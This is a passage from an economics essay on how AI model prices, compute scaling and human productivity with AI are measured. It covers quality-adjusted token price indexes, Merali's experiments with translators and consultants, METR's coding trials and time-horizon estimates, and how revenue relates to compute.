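|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.4-fold |
| Launch prices of leading models | 24.5% | 3.2-fold |
| The same prices divided by capability score | 38.5% | 4.0-fold |
| Cheapest model in each tier, adjusted for longer answers | 94% | 39-fold |

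Over two years, that is the difference between 16-fold and about 1,500-fold growth. The sample in Bontadini and colleagues is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted fall runs from 14% to 56% a year. But even with a 56% fall, output would grow less than sixfold a year.

Much of the gap arises because the two indexes track the prices of different purchases. Developers often launch a new flagship at about the same price as the old one, so someone who always buys the flagship gets better answers for similar money. Someone satisfied with GPT-4's quality can keep switching to cheaper models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes the same split in August 2026, with prices falling for low-end and mid-range models while flagship prices hold steady or fall more slowly.

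DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, cost $1.37 per million tokens, about 3% of GPT-4's launch price. Bontadini and colleagues leave it out of their trend because they regard its price as a newcomer's attempt to break into the market. In an index of the cheapest models, by contrast, a release like this can set the price for its whole tier.

Even some cheap models fall in price more slowly than the cheapest model of a given quality. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, equivalent to annual falls of about 47% and 36%.

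### Dividing by an arbitrary score

Adjusting for capability is also a problem because benchmark indexes don't show how many times more capable one model is than another. The Celsius scale has the same limitation. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 10, because the scale's zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio is 1.36. Epoch AI warns that the absolute values of its index are meaningless by themselves and that the scale is arbitrary. It set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point difference is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a score of 150 does not represent 1.5 times as much capability as a score of 100.

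Dividing a price by such a score gives a result that depends on where the scale starts. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162.5. Subtracting the same number from every score changes the price index, even though the differences between models stay the same. The last column below combines the annual growth in the score with the 24.5% annual fall in token prices.

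| Scale | GPT-4 | Claude Fable 5 | Ratio | Fall in adjusted price per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 126.2 | 162.5 | 1.29 | about 30% |
| Every score lowered by 100 | 26.2 | 62.5 | 2.39 | about 42% |
| Every score lowered by 120 | 6.2 | 42.5 | 6.86 | about 58% |

None of these scales is more correct than the others. A measure with a natural zero, such as task length, can give an even larger number. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete. If that relationship held throughout, the 36-point gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 would mean that models could complete tasks about 150 times longer. Dividing prices by task length would then give a fall of about 84% a year, although a task's value does not necessarily rise in proportion to its length.

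The scores in the draft's appendix also seem inconsistent with the published ones. For GPT-5, Bontadini and colleagues give a price index of 13.3 before the capability adjustment and 7.6 after it, with GPT-4 set to 100 in both cases. Dividing the first by the second implies that GPT-5 scored 1.75 times as high as GPT-4, but the ratio is 1.19 in Epoch AI's published scores. With the published scores, the adjusted price would fall about 30% a year, so much of the quality adjustment appears to come from this discrepancy.

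An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the Epoch index to IQ. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the statistical model behind the test sets the spacing between scores. The essay adds that people choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind, so an apparent acceleration on several measures at once could be a shared artefact of those choices.

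*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with thousands of benchmark scores, and concludes that the measured rate of decline in quality-adjusted prices depends almost entirely on the method. It also finds that the effective prices buyers pay have stagnated since reasoning models arrived, even though prices per token have fallen.

### What buyers do when tokens get cheaper

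The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but Demirer and colleagues find that the average price buyers paid did not fall with it. During 2025, the average price on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and fluctuated between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. If buyers simply wanted more of the same, the average price would have fallen along with the lowest.

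Buyers move to better models quickly and in large numbers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. The token-weighted median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, on an index of benchmark results from the company Artificial Analysis. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a newer version of the study in summer 2026. Its abstract, posted by the journal's managing editor (Taylor, 2026), repeats the thousandfold fall and emphasises that demand for intelligence varies widely between applications.

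In late 2025, the scores and prices of the models people used varied widely by task. Models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Translation users paid $0.17 per million input tokens, while users working on search engine optimisation paid $1.40. The best model was apparently not worth its price for many jobs, since even at the 90th percentile of tokens, the model used scored only about 0.6, while the best available scored above 0.7.

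Most buyers do not choose the cheapest model of a given quality. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost almost 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, but they supplied only about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025. Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss, in which case an index of the cheapest models overstates how fast the price of equivalent quality falls. Otherwise, most buyers are undervaluing open models and missing real savings.

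Market prices offer an alternative to both indexes. Across 152 models on sale in December 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that each additional point on a 100-point benchmark scale was associated with a price about 3.9% higher. This estimates what the market charges for quality, just as a hedonic regression estimates the value of a megahertz. The median score rose by 14 points during 2025, which corresponds to a price about 73% higher. Since the average price paid hardly changed, the price of constant quality fell by about 42% over the year. The estimate is crude because score alone explains only a tenth of the variation in prices, but 42% is much closer to the 38.5% of Bontadini and colleagues than to 94%.

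Better models can also use up the savings from cheaper computation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen, but that for those who want the highest scores, larger models and longer reasoning have offset the savings, and sometimes more than offset them.

Demirer and colleagues also estimate how strongly demand responds to price. Several companies often sell access to the same open-source model, so the researchers could compare sellers' prices and sales for the same model on the same date. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens sold, an elasticity just above one in absolute value. Part of this response comes from customers switching between sellers of the same model, sometimes because OpenRouter's software automatically picks a cheaper one. Total demand for tokens must therefore be less sensitive to price, at least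 in the short run.

The estimate bears on the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource in total. If AI becomes twice as efficient, demand has to more than double for total computation to rise. The estimate suggests that price cuts alone do not raise demand that much in the short run. They might in the long run, since companies need time to find uses for AI and the number of tokens sold has grown enormously.

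The elasticity also makes it possible to estimate what extra output is worth. Suppose a company spends $100 a month on tokens, the price falls 16-fold, and the elasticity is exactly one. The company still spends $100, but gets 16 times as many tokens. At the old price, the additional tokens would be worth $1,500, but that overstates their value, as it did for the office's extra hours of computer time. The actual value of the additional jobs is the area under the demand curve:

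$100 × ln(16) ≈ $277

Measured output has grown 16-fold, but the company is better off by less than three times its original spending. The calculation covers only cheaper tokens of the same quality. A model that can do something new could be worth much more, because it adds new tasks rather than making existing ones cheaper.

More recent data suggest that some buyers have stopped moving up to better models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, according to the payments company Ramp, the price US businesses pay per million tokens had fallen 41% since March and the leading models' share of use was shrinking. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Khazarian, called this a "crack in the AI thesis" because buyers had begun to treat tokens as interchangeable. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, described a split between a few technology-heavy companies that can afford frontier models and everyone else.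 If the shift continues, the cheapest adequate model will become a better guide to what people buy, and the average price will fall faster.

### What official statistics leave out

No official price index covers AI models specifically. AI production is also hard to find in the national accounts, because statisticians divide it among cloud computing, software, professional services and other industries. Revenue figures miss free chatbots, but Korinek and McKelvey's estimate includes the computation behind them because it starts from electricity.

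Bontadini and colleagues estimate that worldwide sales of AI software and services, including AI cloud computing, were about $72 billion in 2025. The figure for AI services in AI GDP is $164 billion for the United States alone, more than twice as high. Free services and companies' use of their own models probably account for some of the difference. The rest could be error in the assumed margin or in the even split between training and inference.

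Official accounts also treat rented AI differently from equipment that a company owns. Statisticians count a company's purchase of a server as investment, but they count its per-token payments for a model as an operating expense, even if the model does the same work. Bontadini and colleagues argue that these payments are rent for capital that someone else owns. International accounting rules agreed in 2025 allow some long contracts for dedicated cloud hardware to count as investment by the user, but they do not cover pay-per-use access, which is how most companies get AI.

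As a result, the accounts record too much AI capital at the companies that supply it and too little at the companies that use it. The total is roughly right, unless the suppliers are earning monopoly profits. The effect on measured productivity is less clear, because counting rent as an expense lowers the measured output of companies that use AI, while leaving out the capital inflates their measured total factor productivity. Bontadini and colleagues expect the first error to be larger while spending on cloud AI is growing quickly, which would make official figures understate productivity growth in the industries that use it.

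For now, the missing price index probably has a modest effect on software statistics. AI companies' sales of $72 billion were about 6% of the world software market in 2025. If an official index showed no price change for that 6% when the true price had fallen 38.5%, it would understate the fall in software prices by about 2.3 percentage points a year. If the true price had fallen 94%, the error would be about 5.6 points. Bontadini and colleagues project, with considerable uncertainty, that AI's share of the software market will reach 79% by 2035. The choice between the two deflators would then dominate any measure of real software output.

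## How much more work people get done when models use more compute

Formulas called scaling laws let AI developers predict fairly well how much better a language model will get at predicting text when they train it with more compute. There is much less evidence on whether the people who use the model get more done. In two experiments by the economist Ali Merali, people seemed to work somewhat faster with models trained on more compute, but the quality of their work improved only in the first experiment.

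### Scaling laws

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its error, called the loss, is higher when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that the loss follows a power law, which means that it is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power:

loss = constant × compute^−0.05

To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%.

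Halving the loss is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because the loss is a logarithm. Cutting it from 6 to 3 raises the probability that the model typically gives the right token from e^−6, or about 1 in 400, to about 1 in 20. The loss also has a floor above zero, because text isn't fully predictable. A model can learn to complete "the capital of France is", but no amount of compute will let it predict with certainty what a stranger will write after "my favourite colour is". Leon Lang points out in a forum post that a scaling curve can appear to bend simply because the loss is getting close to this floor.

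The philosopher Toby Ord argued in January 2025 that these are extremely poor returns. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows with the twentieth power of accuracy, while practical methods in computer science rarely involve powers above three. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and people in most fields would expect 70 times the resources to bring a noticeable improvement. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given accuracy, but Ord notes that they don't change the exponent. He therefore counts the rapid growth of data centres mainly as a cost, though he accepts that the spending could still pay off if much better models are valuable enough.

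CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that raising the computing budget of a code-writing model from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of its programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. If that trend continued, a $1 billion model would reach about 80% and a $1 trillion model 90%. The best actual pass rates were already higher than that, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

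The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, points out that returns to scale have always been diminishing. People who complain about them must mean that models are doing worse than the known power laws predict. A developer who knows a power law's exponent can plan for the diminishing returns, and Ord agrees that the early believers in scaling planned this way because they saw that companies could still afford training runs thousands of times larger.

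Ord and Gwern agree on the arithmetic, but Ord asks how much compute each improvement takes, while Gwern asks whether the improvements have fallen short of the forecast. Answering these questions doesn't establish how useful a lower loss is. Lang notes that a scaling law can hold exactly while models get no better at practical tasks, or get better too slowly to justify the expense.

### Computing power in five older fields

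Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked at fields where people care about the result itself. They collected decades of records on performance and computing power, and estimated how much performance improved with each tenfold increase:

| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
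|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather forecasting | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | −0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in offshore exploratory drilling | +43 percentage points | 85% |

In each field, steady progress required exponential growth in computing power. The US weather agency increased its computing power almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

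Chess shows why computing requirements grow so quickly. If each player always has ten possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead has to consider a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length, width and height of each box takes eight times the computation.

These relationships are less favourable than a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute brings the same percentage gain. A protein-folding program whose score rises from 60 to 66.7 has improved by 11%. The next 6.7 points are a 10% gain, and the same increase from a score of 90 would be only 7%. The elasticity therefore falls as performance improves.

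The evidence is much weaker for some fields than for others. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 publications on protein folding but could find the computing power used for only five models. Two of the five were versions of AlphaFold, which also introduced new methods. The oil estimate comes from one company, BP, because the data for three others were too sparse or unreliable. It also adjusts for drilling getting harder as companies use up the easy sites, which lowers BP's success rate by 14 percentage points a year at a fixed level of computing power. BP would need ten times the computing power about every three years to keep its success rate from falling.

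Performance and computing power both rose over time, so some of the gains attributed to computing power in the last column of the table may have come from other improvements. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal interpretation by citing engineering tests. Weather forecasters, for instance, can run a calculation for twice as long and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that computing power helps, but not that it explains 94% of the progress.

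While chips were rapidly getting cheaper, computing power could grow exponentially without exponential growth in spending. Thompson and colleagues warn that progress in many fields will become too expensive if chips stop getting cheaper so quickly.

### Merali's experiment with translators

In 2024, Merali tested how a language model's compute affects the work of people who use it. Merali preregistered the experiment by filing a plan in advance. Three hundred professional translators, hired through the freelance websites Fiverr and Freelancer, translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, including a passage of fiction and a summary of tax research. Each translator did one task without help and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 randomly assigned language models. Everyone received $10, plus $2 for each translation that professional graders scored at 6 or higher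 out of 7.

Translators took about ten minutes per text on their own and about seven with AI. Among those who had AI, a tenfold increase in the model's training compute went with:

- 12.3% less time per task
- a grade 0.25 points higher on the seven-point scale, or 0.18 standard deviations
- 16.1% higher earnings per minute, including bonuses

The first figure depends somewhat on how it is calculated. Merali divides the average saving, 51 seconds, by the average time with AI, 414 seconds, to get about 12%. A regression on the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to very slow translators, shows a reduction of about 9%. The elasticity of speed with respect to compute is therefore between 0.04 and 0.06.

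Most of the benefit went to slower workers. Translators who had taken longer than the median on the first task saved 21.1% of their time with each tenfold increase in compute, while the faster half saved 4.9%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a trial with 4,867 software developers. Access to an AI coding assistant raised their productivity by 26% on average, but senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

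Random assignment makes the comparison between translators fair, but the models with more compute also tended to be newer, with better algorithms and data. An experiment with 13 models cannot fully separate these influences, so some of the gain that Merali attributes to compute may come from better methods.

### Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers

The second experiment, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, used tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should open a factory in Greece, using two long documents from the International Monetary Fund. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7. Merali again randomly assigned each participant a model or none. The models ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023,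 to GPT-5, released in 2025.

The paper reports that AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%, and Merali's ten-year projection starts from that figure. But the increase in the raw averages is smaller, from 98 cents to $1.47 a minute, or 50%. The average time per task fell by only about 6%, which could easily be chance. Average earnings per minute can rise much more than average time falls because a few very fast workers can pull up the earnings average. Someone who finishes a $15 task in five minutes earns $3 a minute, nine times as much as someone who takes 45 minutes.

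The saving of 6.3% in time for each tenfold increase in training compute means that people did 1/0.937 times as much work per hour:

elasticity = log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.937) ≈ 0.03

Strictly, the regression coefficient implies 5.9% less time, or 6.3% more tasks per hour, but the elasticity still rounds to 0.03. At that elasticity, doubling the work done per hour would take about ten billion times the compute.

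The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more, so the data are consistent both with no effect on speed and with the larger effect that Merali measured more precisely among translators.

Merali also finds that each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by about 8%, and attributes 56% of this to compute and 44% to better algorithms. However, the yearly figure comes from a regression that includes the people without AI and treats them as if they had used a model from November 2022. Even if every model saved people 15% of their time, whatever its release date, the regression would show improvement over the years, because the slower workers without AI would all sit at the start of the timeline. The compute estimate uses only people who had AI, so subtracting it from the yearly figure doesn't reliably show how much algorithms contributed.

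The main finding concerns quality. For the tasks that required only analysis and writing, Merali also had graders score answers that the models produced without a person:

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weakest models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with any model | 4.3 |

With ten times the compute, the models' own answers improved by 0.51 points, but the average grade for work people did with the models stayed at about 4.3. People improved the answers of weak models, while they made worse those answers from the strongest models that would have scored 5 or 6 on their own.

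This result is statistically firmer than the one on speed. The estimated change in people's grades was −0.03 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from about −0.33 to +0.27. The models' own improvement was well above that range.

### Why people may limit the gain

One of Merali's suggestions is that people stop once the work seems good enough. The pay scheme would have encouraged this, since a grade of 7 earned no more than a 5. But the average grade was below 5, so many participants could have doubled their pay by doing better.

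Participants may not have known how to improve the model's answers. Merali suggests that people can improve an answer only if it is not much better than what they could have produced themselves. A consultant may delete a caveat without seeing why it matters, or make a clear paragraph less clear by rewriting it in their own style. Participants may also have asked the model for help with only parts of the task, whereas the models working alone received all of it. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

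In the first experiment, by contrast, quality rose with compute. A model's translation is usually ready to hand in, and a professional translator can quickly judge whether it is right. A business report has to combine facts from several places, and its quality is harder to judge. If this explains the difference, the limit depends on the type of work and may not apply to everyone who uses AI.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a worker's beliefs about AI could affect output. The worker divides limited time between doing each project carefully and doing more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always increases the amount of successful work. A worker who underrates the AI spends too long on each project and gains more slowly. One who overrates it may become so careless that the amount of successful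 work falls.

For example, a lawyer might check 16 AI-drafted contracts a day and get 95% of them right, or about 15. When a better model arrives, the lawyer trusts it too much, rushes through 24 contracts and gets 60% right, or about 14. Qi and Wang prove that this can happen under their assumptions, but they don't measure how often it happens. Overconfidence doesn't explain the grades in Merali's experiment well, because people who handed in the strongest models' answers unchanged would have scored higher.

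Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, proposes a limit that would apply even to people with accurate beliefs. Some decisions in a task are new to the AI, and a person has to make them. Liang compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that work on many parts of a problem at once. In its simplest form, if a person must do a fraction h of the work and AI does the rest s times faster, then:

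overall speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

If h, the share of a task's time that needs a person, is 20%, an AI that is 10 times faster speeds up the whole task 3.6 times. One that is 100 times faster speeds it up only 4.8 times, and the speedup can't exceed 5 times however fast the AI is. Better models can raise that limit if they reduce the number of decisions that need a person. Liang presents the idea as a framework consistent with existing data and has not tested it in an experiment.

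These findings apply to people who stay involved in the task. In Merali's second experiment, some participants would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged. Work that AI does entirely without people would avoid this problem.

### Trials with coding agents

Merali's participants typed questions into a chat window and got text back. Their models couldn't open a spreadsheet, run an analysis and correct mistakes in it, as AI agents now do. The tasks were also short. The estimates cover only training compute, but newer models also use a lot of inference compute to reason before they answer. So the experiments are a poor guide to what people can do with agents in 2026.

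Most of the newer evidence comes from software development. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them more than 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them time.

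METR (2026) reported results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools, including agents. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

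In the first trial, the 16 developers as a group took 19% longer with AI. Within about a year, the ten who returned took 18% less time with it. With an elasticity of 0.03, a year's fivefold growth in compute would bring an improvement of only about 5%. The sample is far too small to replace Merali's estimate, and the ten may not have been typical of the original group. But the comparison suggests that changing how people use AI can matter more than giving them a larger model in the same chat window.

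A METR survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, suggests a larger effect. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If compute grew fivefold over that year, the elasticity would be about 0.27, nine times Merali's estimate. If better algorithms made effective compute grow fiftyfold, the elasticity with respect to effective compute would be about 0.11.

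These estimates may be unreliable, because the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR's early look at respondents' public work suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

None of this newer research repeats Merali's design by giving some people a stronger agent than others. As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted data from a randomised trial of the productivity benefits of extra capability. Nobody has yet shown whether people also limit the quality of work they do with agents.

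Faster coding can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, describes data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. A trial that times only the person writing the code will therefore overstate the gain to the team. The teams weren't necessarily worse off overall, since a large percentage increase in a small number of bugs may do little harm.

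Measuring the gain is also difficult because people choose different work when they have AI. Epoch AI estimated how much longer engineers' work with OpenAI's coding agent Codex would have taken without AI. It treats this estimate as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or something else. For example, an engineer might spend an hour using an agent to build a dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week. If the engineer would never have spent a week on it, the benefit is the value of the dashboard minus the value of the hour.

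Companies may also need to change how they work before they see the largest gains. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) interviewed people at 58 companies that use its model Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Customers of an AI company are not a representative sample, and interviews can't show how large the gains were. But a trial that gives one person the same task with and without AI would miss any gain from reorganisation, which can take a company years.

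## Why a small gain in capability can be worth a great deal

Merali's experiments found small gains from compute, but they covered only tasks that people could finish without AI, usually within half an hour. A better model may be worth far more when it makes a new kind of job possible, such as repairing a large program overnight without supervision. If such gains continue, the value of AI could grow as fast as compute even though capability grows much more slowly.

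### Exponential value

In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input grows tenfold, so going from 100 to 1,000 chips helps only as much as going from 10 to 100 did. The pseudonymous blogger just a tourist, in *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, argues that value may grow exponentially with capability, which would cancel out the logarithm. In symbols:

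capability = a × ln(compute) + b

value = c × exp(g × capability)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

value = constant × compute^(a × g)

The elasticity of value with respect to compute is therefore a × g, and value grows at least as fast as compute only if that product is at least one. The blogger's version, which the post calls a toy equation, sets the product to one.

Epoch AI's capability index rises about 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so value would have to double about every 4.5 points to grow in proportion to compute. If it doubled only every 15 points, the elasticity would be 0.3. When the index launched, the length of task that models can complete was doubling roughly every five points, close to the required rate. With a doubling every five points, ten times the compute would bring three doublings, or tasks eight times as long, which is an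 elasticity of 0.9. Better algorithms probably account for some of this gain.

The argument assumes that both relationships continue to hold and that a customer gains as much from a better model when every competitor has it too. But diminishing returns in capability do not refute the argument, because only the product a × g matters, and g is much harder to measure than a.

One reason to expect a high g is that many jobs require a minimum level of capability. "just a tourist" points out that a self-driving car that is almost safe is a liability, and a trading model slightly below break-even loses money. Similarly, people can delegate work to a coding agent that can work for hours and test its own program, while a weaker one only helps them type.

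Suppose a company pays an analyst $100 to write a report. An AI draft costs almost nothing, but checking it takes $30 worth of someone's time, and if it is wrong, the analyst writes the report anyway. If the draft has a probability p of being right, the company saves $100 × p − $30 on average. When p is below 30%, the AI is not worth using. Raising p from 35% to 40% doubles the saving, from $5 to $10, but raising it from 80% to 90% increases the saving by only a fifth, from $50 to $60.

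Value rises steeply just after capability passes a threshold, then levels off. For total value to keep doubling, each new batch of tasks has to be worth as much as everything AI could do before. The blog post gives plausible examples of thresholds, but no measurements of how much more work AI could do after passing the next one.

### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks offer a more precise reason why small improvements can matter. Suppose a model has the same chance e of making a mistake at every step, the mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives:

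n ≈ 0.69 ÷ e

Halving the error therefore doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time.

| Accuracy at each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |

If a model's score on a test of single steps rose from 99% to 99.9%, the gain would be less than one percentage point, but the model could handle tasks ten times as long.

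The compute an AI needs to complete longer tasks depends on how quickly its errors fall as compute grows. If they fell as slowly as the loss in the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute would lengthen the tasks by only 12%. Task length would grow in proportion to compute only if ten times the compute cut errors to a tenth.

Real tasks also depart from the formula. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert would need. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, its horizon at 80% success would be about 44 minutes. The measured horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

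This is partly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the model had had an even chance of success on every task, it would have had the same result all six times on only about 3% of them.

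When a model lacks a skill that a task requires, making fewer careless mistakes does not help. Mistakes can also be linked, because an early misunderstanding may spoil everything that follows. But an agent that tests its work can recover. If it catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to a tenth, and by the formula it can complete tasks ten times as long, even though it makes mistakes as often as before.

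### How long a task models can finish

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

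Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold a year. That is an elasticity of about 1.4 relative to training compute, which grows fivefold a year, and about 0.6 relative to effective compute, which may be growing fiftyfold. On this measure, capability has grown faster than physical compute, probably in large part because of better methods.

An AI's value need not grow as fast as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or models could divide them up. In a long task, such as debugging a complicated system, each step depends on what came before. A business with many such projects might gain enormously from AI that can complete longer tasks, while one that mostly needs one-hour jobs done would gain little.

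The tasks also differ from ordinary work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The human completion times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish the same work much faster.

Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the company's Fable 5.1, but limited that conclusion to verifiable tasks.

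Increasing task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with the logarithm of length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more to someone forecasting AI progress than to a customer, who cares how much human work the model replaces rather than how hard the work was for the model.

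Data from inside AI companies suggest far shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the results of real work at OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models, while the central estimates from real work were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizon was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. A comparison of the same models at 80% success gave smaller ratios of 33 and 41.

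The benchmark figure in this comparison is an estimate based on Epoch AI's index, not a direct METR measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. But errors of this kind would have to be very large to close a 33-fold gap. METR's figures are good evidence of rapid progress on well-defined technical work, but much weaker evidence of how long a model can safely work unsupervised on an employee's ordinary assignments.

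### Problems no earlier model could solve

Older models could not produce some recent results, however many attempts they made. The economist Noah Smith, in an article republished by Asia Times, describes how an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. Another model solved an important open question in quantum cryptography. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites AI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

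If a computer can check the answers, the average cost of a solution is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts therefore costs $1,000 per solution. A better model that costs $50 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $100 per solution. If the cheaper model never succeeds, it can't replace the better one at any price. Price indexes for AI leave out this kind of gain.

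However, a result is not valuable just because there is no other way to get it. Smith notes that people still live much as they did before these breakthroughs, and that slightly more Americans drive long-distance trucks than a decade ago. A proof may take decades to become useful, if it ever does. The amount customers pay for AI is more direct evidence of its present value.

### Anthropic's revenue and its compute

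Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the company's compute grew fivefold, as it did for frontier training runs generally, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute was about 1.6.

The company's accounts show that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 14 times as high as a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers rose 135% to $2.4 billion, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If its chips became cheaper at the industry's average rate, the compute used to serve customers may have grown about 3.5-fold. Customers were clearly paying far more per calculation than before.

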